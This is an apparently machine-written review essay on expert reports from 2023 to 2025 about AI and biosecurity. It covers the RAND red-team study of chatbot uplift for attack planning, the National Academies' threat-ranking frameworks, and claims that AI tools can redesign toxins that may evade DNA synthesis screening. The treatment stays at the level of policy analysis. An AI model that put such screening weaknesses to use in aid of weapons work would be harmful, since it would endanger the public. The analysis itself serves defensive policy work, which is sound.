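# Expert commission and national academy reports on AI and biosecurity, 2023–2025

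## The reports, the bodies behind them and the terms they use

Biosecurity is the effort to keep dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the means of making them, away from people who would use them to do harm. Between 2023 and 2025, expert bodies, most of them American, examined whether artificial intelligence makes that effort harder. They included the US National Academies, a congressional commission, several think tanks and university centres, and the scientists who advise the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Much of their apparent disagreement arises because they studied different AI systems, used different methods and worked for different clients.

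### What prompted the reports

Concern about AI and biosecurity slightly predates ChatGPT. In 2022, researchers retrained a drug-discovery AI model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Kuiken (2023) explained to members of Congress in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* that in under six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' thresholds, including known chemical warfare agents and new compounds with even higher predicted toxicity.

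ChatGPT's release in November 2022 added the fear that a chatbot might coach a novice. In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues had students question chatbots about creating a pathogen. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) later objected that the prompts were so detailed that they may already have contained the information the students wanted. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned a Senate subcommittee on AI oversight about AI's biological risks, while the AI researcher Andrew Ng told a Senate forum that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped". *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites both men as examples of the disagreement that made an experiment worth running.

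On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most advanced AI systems to test whether their systems could help produce biological or nuclear weapons and to report the results. It also directed the Department of Defense to commission a study from the National Academies. At about the same time, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) and launched it in London alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit.

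The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* in 2024. By then, Vice President Kamala Harris had warned that AI-enabled bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) contributed mostly through short replies to government requests for comment. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had created before these reports appeared, delivered an interim report in December 2023 and a final one on April 8, 2025. The final report is broad, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) is a useful introduction to it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published *Opportunities to Strengthen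 U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in 2025.

| Date | Body | Who asked or paid | Type | Scope | Conclusion in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | NTI: Carter and colleagues | Fidelity Charitable | Think-tank report built on interviews | Chatbots, biological tools, laboratory automation | AI will widen access to biological engineering and needs guardrails now |
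| Jan 2024 | RAND: Mouton and colleagues | RAND's donors and operating income | Red-team study | Chatbots of summer 2023 | No statistically significant effect on the viability of attack plans |
| Aug 2024 | CNAS | No official mandate | Think-tank report | AI and biological security risks in general | If the feared advances come, harm could far exceed COVID-19 |
| 2024–2025 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Often federal agencies' requests for comment | Policy papers and replies | AI models with biological capabilities | Govern, at a minimum, AI that could help start pandemics |
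| Mar 2025 | National Academies | Department of Defense, under Executive Order 14110 | Consensus study | Biological tools, not general chatbots | Tools can redesign toxins; none can design a virus from scratch |
| Apr 2025 | NSCEB, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service | Congress | Congressional commission | All of biotechnology, including its overlap with AI | The US must act within three years or fall behind China |
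| 2025 | CSIS | No official mandate | Think-tank report | AI-enabled bioterrorism | Federal testers should evaluate the most capable biological tools |

Two other efforts have narrower subjects. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and RAND Europe scored biological tools individually. The scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) examined AI in chemistry, which most of the reports in the table treat as a minor topic.

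The scope column matters more than the conclusions. RAND tested chatbots and the Academies' committee excluded general chatbots, so RAND's null result and the committee's finding about toxins cannot contradict each other. The models RAND tested are also now more than three years old.

### Who writes such reports, and who checks them

Of these reports, a consensus study goes through the most formal checking. The National Academies are a private institution that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the nation on science. They appoint a committee to answer a written question, the "statement of task", and the whole committee endorses the answer. The 2025 committee had twelve members, drawn from universities, a government genome institute, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, each serving as an individual. It held three public meetings between August and October 2024. Nine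 outside reviewers then criticised the draft in confidence. They did not see the final version and were not asked to endorse it, so their names in the report do not imply that they agree with it.

The National Academies committee saw no classified material, so its members described their work as an account of what the tools can do. The work does not include a threat assessment, which would cover who might be trying to misuse a tool and with what resources.

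A congressional commission has a more political job. Congress set up the NSCEB through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, as an independent body within the legislative branch, and four of its twelve members sit in the House or Senate. It was asked to examine American security and competitiveness across biotechnology, with AI as one subject among many. Members and staff of such a commission can hold security clearances, so they may see evidence that outside researchers don't. Its work is mainly tested after publication, when legislators decide which of its 49 recommendations to turn into law.

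Think tanks choose their own questions, raise their own money and check their work in different ways. Mouton and colleagues used no classified information or security clearances, and they named their reviewers, most of whom held RAND posts. Carter and colleagues drew on interviews with more than 30 specialists, but the recommendations are the authors' own. Their funder, Fidelity Charitable, passes on money from individual donors, so readers can learn little from its name about who wanted the work done. Staff at Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA, and Google DeepMind, which builds AI models, also commented on the draft. Both firms know the subject well and have a stake in how governments regulate it.

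A treaty advisory board has the narrowest remit. The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts advises the director-general, who passes the advice to governments. The board can consider toxins, which both the chemical and biological weapons treaties cover, but not contagious disease. Because its members come from many countries, it is also unlikely to see any one country's intelligence.

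These bodies draw on a small pool of people. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author of the 2022 toxicity experiment, reviewed the Academies' draft, as did a RAND researcher. Sean Ekins, another co-author, contributed to the committee's first information-gathering meeting, and Gigi Kwik Gronvall of Johns Hopkins sat on the committee. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, supplied 18 of the 45 people who played attackers for RAND, and one of its staff commented on NTI's draft. With so few experts available, this overlap is not improper, but it makes agreement between two of these reports weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

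### From a design on a screen to a living thing

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns mainly from text. Someone with no scientific training can ask it to explain a paper or suggest why an experiment failed. An AI-enabled biological tool learns from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences, and its users are usually specialists. AlphaFold, the best-known example, predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its developers trained it on about 200,000 protein structures that had been determined by experiment. Carter and colleagues use the term "biodesign tools" to mean much the same as "AI-enabled biological tools".

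The two kinds overlap. CRISPR-GPT is a language model that helps design gene-editing experiments, and the Academies' committee included models like it in its scope because they learn from biological data. Researchers at RAND have since examined another complication, which is that an LLM agent (a language model that operates other software) might run a specialist tool for a user who could not run it alone.

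Biological engineers use a design–build–test–learn cycle, for example to develop a washing powder enzyme that works in cold water.

1. **Design.** Its scientists use a model to propose a few hundred protein sequences that might do the job.
2. **Build.** They obtain DNA that encodes those proteins and put it into bacteria, which produce the enzymes.
3. **Test.** They measure how well each enzyme removes stains in cold water. Most will probably disappoint.
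4. **Learn.** They use the measurements to improve the next round of designs.

According to the National Academies committee, AI helps most at the design stage of this loop and in generating ideas before it, and gives some help in analysing results. In drug discovery, an AI tool can propose thousands of candidate molecules in days, work that would probably take researchers years. Building and testing are still physical work. Automated laboratories, or "foundries", can speed them up, but most serve one particular purpose and still need a great deal of money and human attention.

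Unlike a faked video, which can do damage as a file, a viral genome in a file harms nobody until someone makes the virus, and a design that looks good on a screen may not work. The November 2026 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* retains this caution after three years of fast progress in AI. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise separates "planning and design" from "physical execution".

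Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing, fills part of the gap. A recipe gives the ingredients for bread, but a baker knows from the feel of the dough when to stop kneading, and laboratory work requires many similar judgments. Carter and colleagues listed tacit knowledge among the barriers that a malicious novice with a chatbot would still face, along with money, infrastructure and materials. Mouton and colleagues started from a more worrying precedent, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological attack failed, in their account, because its members did not understand the bacterium they were using. An LLM might have supplied what the cult lacked if it was knowledge that can be written down, but probably not if it was practical skill. Much of the dispute about chatbots is over how much of the knowledge needed for an attack is of each kind.

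### Uplift, and over what baseline

Uplift is the extra capability that a person gains from an AI system, compared with what they could do without it. It depends on the resources they already have, so a chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. To measure uplift beyond internet access, Mouton and colleagues gave every team the internet and only some teams an LLM, and had experts score the resulting plans on a nine-point scale. In a hypothetical example, if the internet-only teams averaged 4 and the LLM teams 5, the measured uplift would be one point, though with only a handful of teams, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

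The Academies' committee used a related term, ΔAI ("delta AI"), for the capability that biological tools add to what biologists could already do. The baseline is the state of the science rather than any particular person's ability. A tool could have a large ΔAI and still give nothing to a novice who cannot use it.

### What synthesis screening does

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and ordering is one of the few points at which someone can inspect a design before it is made. In nucleic acid synthesis screening, the supplier checks who the customer is and compares the ordered sequence with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that contribute to the harmful properties of a pathogen or toxin. An order for a washing-powder enzyme passes without further checks, but if an order matches part of a dangerous virus, the supplier should ask who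 the buyer is and what the material is for.

Screening catches only people who use a supplier that screens. In 2023 screening was largely voluntary in the United States, but a White House policy of November 2026 now ties it to federal research funding. Screening is also weaker against designs that resemble nothing on the list. The National Academies committee judged that existing tools can design simple toxins that may escape detection, and Carter and colleagues wanted suppliers to check what a sequence would do as well as what it looks like.

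### More attackers or worse attacks, known agents or new ones

AI could enable more people to carry out attacks that experts can already carry out. It could also increase the worst harm that anyone, experts included, can cause. If 100 people could each kill 1,000 others, raising either number tenfold would multiply the possible toll by ten, but the two changes call for different defences. Controlling what chatbots tell the public makes sense if the danger is more attackers. If the danger is a few skilled people with a worse weapon, refusals by a public chatbot will matter less than who can use the specialist tools and the data behind them. Chatbots come up mostly in arguments about the number of attackers, and biological tools in arguments about the worst case, although an LLM agent that can run the tools would blur that division.

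The reports also differ over whether to worry about known agents or new ones. The National Academies committee noted that many pathogens and toxins could do harm without any engineering, and the public literature describes them. Carter and colleagues thought that the LLMs of 2023 could introduce a novice to such agents but were unlikely to produce designs that nobody had published. They thought biological tools might produce new designs, and might in time produce something worse than nature would, but they left open whether these tools could ever reliably design anything as complex as a pathogen.

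The distinction between known and new agents does not always match the one between more attackers and worse harm. A redesigned toxin is new, yet the Academies' committee expected the damage from one to stay local. If AI helped more people obtain a pandemic virus that science already knows, the worst case would become more likely but no worse.

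## The 2018 National Academies framework for ranking biological threats

The National Academies committee that assessed AI-enabled biological tools in 2025 borrowed its method for weighing biological dangers from *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a National Academies report by an earlier committee chaired by Michael Imperiale. The report came out more than four years before ChatGPT. Synthetic biology is a loose term for the concepts and tools that let people modify organisms or create new ones, mostly for purposes such as making medicines or cleaning up pollution. The Department of Defense funded the study to learn which misuses of the field were most worrying, how soon they might become possible and what the government could do about them.

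Experts disagreed at the time about how much new tools such as genome editing changed the threat. In 2016 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, discussed genome editing under the heading of weapons of mass destruction. Sceptics replied that the new tools changed little, because natural pathogens might be easier to use and just as effective.

The committee rated capabilities, meaning things an attacker might manage to do, rather than technologies. For example, making an existing bacterium more dangerous is a capability, and gene editing, a technology with mostly harmless uses, is only one way to do it. In *NASEM Report*, an account of the briefing at the report's release, Denton (2018) thought the focus on capabilities might be the study's most influential feature, because much of the biosecurity literature had concentrated on technologies and particular kinds of research.

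### The four factors

The National Academies committee judged each capability on four factors, which it divided into thirteen elements. In an appendix, it offered sample questions for each element and warned that the list was incomplete.

Usability of the technology covers how easily someone could do the biology. This depends on how large and complex the thing to be made is, whether others have shown that a procedure works, and how much tacit knowledge it takes. It also covers how fast the technology is changing, such as whether researchers publish significant improvements every year and whether demand from several markets is driving development. Finally, it covers barriers, such as whether design and testing would hold up the work if building DNA became much easier.

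The framework treats usability as a weapon as a separate factor because an organism grown in a laboratory is still far from being a weapon. This factor covers whether an attacker could produce enough of an agent and deliver it, how many people it could harm, whether it would spread from person to person and how predictable the result would be. For many of the capabilities it considered, the National Academies committee found that these demands "tempered" the concern raised by the laboratory science alone. Many of these demands also held back biological weapons in the past.

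Under "requirements of actors", the committee asked what a person or group would need. It considered whether one kind of expertise would be enough or the work would take a team from several fields. It also considered the cost of equipment, materials, staff and premises, and of keeping the project hidden. An ordinary biotechnology facility might already have most of what the work requires, in which case the attacker would need much less of what the committee called an "organizational footprint".

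Potential for mitigation covers whether rules could prevent the capability from developing, whether health agencies would recognise an outbreak as an attack, whether investigators could trace the weapon to its makers, and whether vaccines, drugs and public health measures would limit the damage.

All four ratings measure the level of concern. A "high" for mitigation therefore means that defence would be difficult, and a "high" for requirements of actors means that the requirements are easy to meet.

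### From answers to a ranking

The committee first published the National Academies' *A Proposed Framework for Identifying Potential Biodefense Vulnerabilities Posed by Synthetic Biology* (2017) and asked scientists and security specialists for comments. It then revised the framework and applied it to twelve capabilities. For each one, members discussed the factors in turn, then set an overall level of concern relative to the other capabilities.

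No formula converts the factor ratings into the overall level. In the 2017 document, the committee warned users against treating the framework as a "checklist" or giving every consideration equal weight. It also pointed out that one factor may deserve little concern unless another is present.

Denton reports the full ratings for one capability, using microbes to make harmful chemicals inside the human body. The committee rated it medium-high on usability of the technology, medium on usability as a weapon because of unsolved biological problems, medium on requirements of actors because the work would take a lot of expertise, and high on mitigation. If medium counts as 3 and high as 5, the average is 3.75, a little short of medium-high. The committee still put the capability in its top group. The ranking is relative, so 3.75 could come first if everything else scored lower, but the committee's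 stated reason was that the novelty of such an attack would strain the available defences. Mitigation alone therefore seems to have strongly influenced the placement. Patrick Boyle, a committee member at the briefing, said this result had surprised him most.

| Relative concern in 2018 | Capabilities | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Re-creating known disease-causing viruses; making existing bacteria more dangerous; making harmful chemicals inside the body | Usable technology for the viruses and bacteria; novelty for the chemicals |
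| Moderate to high | Making existing viruses more dangerous; manufacturing chemicals through natural biological pathways | Available technology, but limits from biology and skill |
| Moderate | Manufacturing chemicals through newly designed pathways; altering the human microbiome, immune system or genome to cause harm | Conceivable, but short of knowledge and technology |
| Lower | Re-creating known disease-causing bacteria; creating new pathogens | Major problems of design and execution |
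| Minimal | Human gene drives | Would take generations to spread |

A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a population by inheritance, which makes it a very slow weapon against people. Gene drives might spread faster in insects, crops or livestock, but the committee's remit covered only direct threats to human health and to military personnel's ability to do their jobs.

In 2018 the committee ranked new pathogens near the bottom because too little was known about what a new virus or bacterium would need to survive at all. This is the most interesting ranking in relation to AI, since many people fear that AI design tools could produce such pathogens. Better predictive models might narrow the gap in knowledge about survival, given the right data.

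The committee's summary is less reliable on the top group. It describes all three capabilities as based on technology and knowledge "readily available to a wide array of actors". But making chemicals inside the body received a medium rating because of the high level of expertise needed, so the factor ratings are a better guide than the one-line description of a tier.

### Bottlenecks, and the place of machine learning

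The National Academies committee listed the constraints on every capability except gene drives, along with developments that would ease them. Some constraints are gaps in knowledge, such as how genes produce an organism's more complex traits or how the immune system works. Others are practical, such as the difficulty of assembling long stretches of DNA or manufacturing on a large scale. Officials can use the list to watch for these developments and revisit a rating when one occurs.

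One advance can affect several capabilities. A better understanding of the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body, would ease the constraint on two in different tiers. The committee also marked the developments that commercial demand was likely to drive, which will probably arrive even if no one pursues them for weapons. It cautioned that some methods, particularly those that test large numbers of variants, might overcome a barrier even if the gap in knowledge remains.

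The National Academies committee gave machine learning a modest place, including it in a table of eighteen concepts and tools, with protein structure prediction as a separate row. It discussed machine learning mainly under "automated biological design", meaning software that makes decisions that would otherwise need an expert or a great deal of time. Members already saw software learning from each round of the design–build–test–learn cycle, and they thought it might eventually replace human designers entirely. Designing a new protein that worked as precisely as a natural one was still a future possibility. AlphaFold's breakthrough in predicting protein structures came in 2021.

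Elsewhere, the report discusses machine learning as part of laboratory automation, in a chapter on technologies from other fields that might make weapons easier to develop. The committee worried that automated design combined with cheap, fast testing would reduce how much an attacker needed to know. It also counted computation among the possible defences, as a way to detect attacks and trace their source.

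None of the twelve capabilities is an AI capability, because the framework rates what people could do rather than the tools they would use. AI changes the answers to the framework's questions, so the 2025 committee could use the framework without redesigning it.

### What a better design tool changes

In a hypothetical example, a capability is initially of low overall concern because existing design software is mediocre, the product would be hard to make in quantity and deliver, the work needs a skilled team, and current defences would cope fairly well. Then someone releases an excellent AI design tool. Later, commercial laboratories become so automated that a customer with little training can have designs built and tested.

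| Factor (level of concern) | Before | With the design tool | With the tool and automated laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | Medium | High | High |
| Usability as a weapon | Low | Low | Low |
| Requirements of actors | Low | Low | Medium |
| Potential for mitigation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Plausible overall level | Low | Low | Low to medium |

The tool on its own raises only the rating for usability of the technology, and "high" may be too generous because that factor also covers building and testing. The attackers have a better design file, but they still have to make the agent, keep it stable and deliver it, and they still need people who can do so. Automated laboratories matter more in this example because they reduce the skill attackers need.

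How much the tool matters, however, depends on how the factors are combined, which the committee left to judgment. Suppose a group has a 20 per cent chance of getting the design right, then a 10 per cent chance of producing the agent and a 10 per cent chance of delivering it. Its overall chance of success is 0.2 per cent. If the tool raises the first figure to 80 per cent, the overall chance becomes 0.8 per cent. An assessor who looks for the weakest link will conclude that little has changed, because production and delivery still stop almost every attempt. The framework also allows an assessor to multiply the probabilities and conclude that the danger has quadrupled, which is hard to dismiss if the harm is a pandemic.

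Overall concern would also rise if the tool's designs defeated existing treatments, because concern about mitigation would then increase along with concern about usability. It would rise, too, if design were the only thing an attacker lacked. A state laboratory with trained staff and production facilities has already overcome many of the obstacles that keep the other ratings low for everyone else, so a better design tool could matter a great deal to it. Giving each capability a single rating for all kinds of attackers tends to hide this.

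### Why the committee ranked, and how far to trust the result

The National Academies committee did not give probabilities because, like its 2025 successor, it saw no intelligence on possible attackers. It therefore avoided the word "risk", which it took to mean the likelihood and severity of harm. Instead it used "concern" and defined the level of concern as the "relative intensity of the committee's opinion". The open process allowed more scientists to take part, and the Defense Department could later add classified information to produce its own risk estimate.

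Lists of dangerous pathogens, the traditional approach, miss any misuse that involves no pathogen. The National Academies committee also considered open-ended red-teaming, in which people imagine how an adversary would attack. It objected that there were too few real cases to learn from, that imaginable misuses were almost limitless, and that general conclusions rarely follow from particular scenarios. RAND's later chatbot experiment used red-teaming to answer a much narrower question.

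Given those constraints, a structured opinion seems to me​‌ a reasonable thing to have asked for.

The framework gives the reasons behind each rating, so critics can find the step they reject, and another group can repeat the exercise years later and compare results. But the ranking is still one committee's opinion, and a different panel could accept every factual answer and produce a different order by weighting the factors differently. The committee acknowledged that experts are poor at describing how confident they are. Later studies collected numerical forecasts from experts, which have the same problem, though events can at least prove them wrong.

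The mitigation ratings have the least evidence behind them, because the National Academies committee did not examine current preparedness in depth or estimate how well particular defences would work. Difficulty of mitigation was the committee's main reason for putting the production of chemicals inside the body in the top group, so that placement is probably less well supported than the other two in that group.

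The ranking also cannot settle the argument with the sceptics. *Selected Prior Analyses Used to Inform the Framework*, an appendix to the National Academies' 2018 report, describes an alternative from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon's analysts first asked whether synthetic biology could produce a given agent, and then whether that route had any advantage over other ways of obtaining it. The second question is close to what later researchers call uplift. The committee's own questions address it only in places, and comparing synthetic biology with other kinds of threat was outside its remit. A capability can therefore rank highest and still be a worse choice for an attacker than something found in nature.

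Relative rankings also do not reflect changes that affect all the capabilities at once. If a general-purpose AI system made all twelve somewhat easier, their order might stay the same while the total danger rose. The list of bottlenecks would be more likely to show this change, if someone kept checking it.

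## The 2025 National Academies report on AI-enabled biological tools

Michael Imperiale, who chaired the 2018 study, co-chaired the committee that wrote *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. His co-chair, Lynda Stuart, came from the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, where scientists build some of the best-known AI tools for designing proteins. Patrick Boyle of Ginkgo Bioworks served on both committees. The National Academies added a virologist from the government's research facility at Fort Detrick and specialists in computer security and data privacy.

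Executive Order 14110 called for the study, and the Department of Defense sponsored it. At a briefing in June 2024, officials from the department and the White House told the committee that they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks. President Trump had revoked the order by the time the report came out in March 2025.

The sponsors asked about AI-enabled biological tools that might help someone design a transmissible agent and cause an epidemic or pandemic. The National Academies committee decided to examine smaller, local threats as well. The broader scope affected the findings a good deal, because the one harmful capability the committee clearly attributed to existing tools, redesigning toxins, is a local threat.

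The study covered language models only if they were trained or adapted on biological data, but the committee also considered whether AI agents might one day reduce the tacit knowledge an attacker needs. It also commented on the multiple-choice biology tests used to assess whether LLMs are dangerous. These tests are quick to run and easy to compare, but the committee pointed out that nobody knows what a particular score means. A model that answers biology questions well may or may not give a malicious person usable help.

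Most studies of AI and biological risk had tested chatbots, and the National Academies committee found a "distinct lack" of research on the dangers of biological tools. With little direct evidence, the committee reasoned from what the tools could do in ordinary science and from what biologists know about viruses. *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025) surveyed the models for the committee, from protein tools to genomic language models, which learn from DNA sequences roughly as chatbots learn from text. Soon after the report's release, one committee member wrote in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project that the truth about AI and biology was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people on either side supposed.

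### What counts as ΔAI

The National Academies committee limited ΔAI to the uplift that AI-enabled biological tools "uniquely" provide. For example, researchers can predict some characteristics of pathogens without AI, so an AI tool that predicted them no better would have a ΔAI close to zero.

The committee described ΔAI in words, without a unit or scale. Its size also depends on whether one considers a single step or the whole job. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine designers had to work from a presumed shape for the virus's spike protein, based on related viruses. The measured structure appeared online six weeks after the viral genome was released. The committee thought that AlphaFold or a similar tool could now predict the structure of a comparable protein within hours. ΔAI is therefore nearly six weeks for that step, but much smaller for the whole job of producing a vaccine, because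 trials in people would still take months.

### Toxins, modified pathogens and new viruses

The committee assessed ΔAI for three harmful applications: designing molecules such as toxins, making existing pathogens more virulent, and designing a virus from scratch.

Toxins are the easiest biological threat to design with AI because many of them are single proteins, and protein design is the most advanced part of the field. According to the National Academies committee, existing tools can design new toxins and redesign known ones with different building blocks. The harm would probably stay local because a toxin does not copy itself and can hurt only the people it reaches. Even for toxins, the tools cannot reliably meet many requirements at once, though they can aim for a particular structure or a few properties. They are also poor at predicting how a protein moves and changes shape inside a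 cell. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, shares the committee's concern about detection. The Congressional Research Service cites the institute's warning that current screening tools might miss new AI-designed sequences.

In its chapter on harmful uses, the National Academies committee wrote that making and testing a designed toxin needs "an extensive footprint". In its chapter on medical defences, however, the committee compared designing a toxin with designing a therapeutic antibody and observed that making a single protein involves much less of a bottleneck than making a virus. The physical barrier is therefore weakest for toxins, the one application where the design tools already work.

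Making an existing pathogen more virulent is harder. Virulence often depends on several parts of the genome and on how they interact with the host, and it can change over time. According to the National Academies committee, current tools "may be capable of modeling very specific features that may predict" traits related to virulence. The two uses of "may" leave open how much a malicious user could gain.

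The National Academies committee doubted that the gain is large mainly because the data are often sparse, inconsistent or wrong. When the committee wrote its report, an international repository held more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but researchers had measured the relevant behaviour of only a small fraction of those variants. A model can learn from the sequences alone which changes the virus has tolerated, but it needs measurements to learn what each change does.

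Committee members also made a more philosophical argument. Evolution may be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different results later. If so, even the best AI on the fastest computer could not predict how a modified virus would evolve. This argument is weaker than the one about data, because chaos limits long forecasts much more than short ones, just as meteorologists can predict tomorrow's weather far better than the weather in three months. The committee itself described the unpredictability of viral evolution only as a possibility.

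The National Academies committee was much firmer about viruses designed from scratch. It concluded that no available tool could design one, and it knew of no dataset that developers could use to train such a tool. To design a new viral pathogen, a model would have to predict a structure that works, how much harm the virus would do and how well it would spread. The committee nevertheless considered this the most serious capability that AI might eventually provide, because health authorities would start with no information about the new virus and would respond late.

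### Data as an early sign, production as a barrier

The National Academies committee treated the availability of data as the leading indicator of a new AI capability. A program can reach superhuman strength at chess or Go without new data because people know the rules completely, and the program can use them to improve. The committee explained that nobody has such a complete set of rules for the biology in question, so a model has to find patterns in measurements.

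Those measurements take a long time to collect. Individual laboratories spent decades determining the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from, and they could directly measure the trait scientists wanted to predict, which was the protein's shape. No comparable collection exists for how viruses harm their hosts or spread. If someone has to build one before a dangerous model can exist, officials who track biological data should have some warning.

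It is unclear how much warning a good dataset gives that a capability is coming. The National Academies committee acknowledged that no method exists for working out how much data a model needs. For example, doctors deliver some gene therapies with harmless viruses that cannot reproduce, and researchers have unusually good data linking these viruses' sequences to the cell types they enter. Even so, the committee found that scientists could not design such a virus for a new cell type in a single attempt. They use AI to propose varied candidates, then narrow these down through successive rounds of laboratory work. A good dataset may therefore come long before the capability, or never lead to it.

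Companies have no general obligation to deposit privately funded data in national repositories, so officials who monitor the public databases could miss datasets held by companies.

The National Academies committee's other reason for thinking that AI had not yet transformed the threat was the bottleneck in physical production. But the committee overstated the point when it wrote that the capabilities of AI models do not affect this bottleneck. In the same chapter, it explained that the tools help researchers choose among designs and so reduce laboratory testing to "a potentially manageable number" of attempts.

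The washing-powder enzyme shows why the two statements are hard to reconcile. Suppose one in 1,000 random variants of the enzyme works in cold water, compared with one in 50 of those a model suggests. The scientists would need an average of 1,000 tests to find one that works without the model, and 50 with it. They would need the same kind of laboratory either way, but a small team could run 50 tests in a week or two. Better design can shorten the physical stage even if it never removes it.

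The committee wanted officials to watch for the point when designs need almost no testing. It called a design "zero-shot" if it works without any earlier example to copy, and "one-shot" if it is based on a single example. It also listed three other developments that should cause concern: models that accurately predict how pathogens spread and cause disease, AI designs for fully replicating infectious agents, and better automated laboratories.

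### The if-then strategy

The National Academies committee turned this reasoning into a monitoring plan. Under this plan, if dataset *x* appears, officials should look for capability *y*, and if capability *y* appears, they should look for output *z*. The committee gave two examples that begin with data and two that begin with AI models.

| Type of trigger | If this appears | Then officials should |
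|---|---|---|
| Data | Clear links between viral sequences and measures of virulence | Evaluate whether AI models can predict or design virulence |
| Data | Robust collections of viral sequences linked to data on how disease spreads | Check for new models of transmissibility that could help someone design a threat |
| Model | AI that infers from sequences how pathogens cause disease and spread | Watch for attempts to make existing pathogens more virulent or transmissible |
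| Model | AI that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate | Assess the risk that someone will develop a bioweapon |

The committee called on the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute to choose benchmarks for tracking data and capabilities, and thresholds that would trigger a risk assessment and protective measures. The Commerce Department renamed the institute, a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. The two agencies could test models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Each assessment would use all four factors from the 2018 framework, so a model would not count as a grave threat merely because it was good at design.

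Under this approach, nobody has to predict when a capability will arrive, and no scientist loses access to a tool over a danger that may never materialise. The government also decides in advance what deserves attention, which should make a worrying result harder to explain away.

The National Academies committee left important terms for others to define. Officials would have to decide when a link between sequences and virulence is "clear", when a dataset is "robust" and how often a model must succeed before it can "predictably" generate a virus. The responses in the four examples are also mild, with officials evaluating, checking, watching and assessing. The committee said that crossing a threshold should lead to mitigation too, but none of the examples names a protective measure, so an agency could follow the strategy and produce only assessments.

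### The AI-designed bacteriophages

In September 2025, six months after the report came out, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. They reported using AI models from the Evo family to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the phages worked in the laboratory. Hie had surveyed the field for the committee, and his survey included the original Evo.

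The committee's finding still holds if read narrowly. It described the tools available at the time, and the formal conclusion in the National Academies chapter on design concerns transmissible agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential". Bacteriophages do not infect people. King and colleagues also started from a well-studied natural phage, so their work was not strictly design from scratch, and most of their designs failed.

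Phages are easy to test, which is another reason to be cautious about what the result implies for human disease. They grow quickly in dishes of bacteria, so a team can try hundreds of designs cheaply and safely. No laboratory can run such tests on how a virus would spread through a human population. The models would also need to learn about traits such as virulence, and the data the committee found lacking for this are still lacking.

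The broader versions of the finding have held up less well. The National Academies committee also wrote, without referring to pandemics, that current tools could not design a self-replicating organism "such as a virus" from scratch. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the press release for the report, repeated that no tool could design a novel virus and that no suitable training data were known to exist. Phages with AI-generated genomes appeared within months. Phages are viruses, and many readers would call these ones novel, so anyone who expected the press release's claim to hold for viruses in general for some years would have been surprised.

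The training data are the more troubling part for the committee's method. Evo's developers trained it largely on genomes that other scientists had already made public, and no new dataset on virulence or transmissibility preceded the phages. The advance came from applying a new kind of model to a large amount of existing sequence data, so officials watching only for new datasets would have had no warning. Triggers based on models would have served them better, which is a good reason to give those triggers at least as much weight as those based on data.

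The phage result may meet the last trigger in the table, depending on how officials interpret "predictably". The phages were new viruses that could replicate, but the method usually fails, so it is not very predictable. The committee specified no success rate, so officials could reasonably disagree. The trigger calls only for an assessment, which restricts nobody's research, so it would be sensible to carry one out.

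### Recommendations on surveillance and countermeasures

The National Academies report makes seven recommendations. Only one, the if-then strategy, is mainly about watching for dangerous capabilities. In the other six, the committee asks the government to support research, defences and data. This balance reflects both the sponsors' request and the committee's view that the same limits hold back harmful and beneficial uses of the tools.

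The committee wanted federal agencies to keep funding research on infectious agents and to build disease surveillance networks through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture, in cooperation with health agencies abroad. AI already contributes to this work through systems such as HealthMap, which scans news and other online sources for signs of disease and picked up early COVID-19 cases in China as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. The committee thought that models could soon monitor genetic data continuously, combine them with records of who is falling ill and where, and alert officials to an unusual pathogen in near real time.

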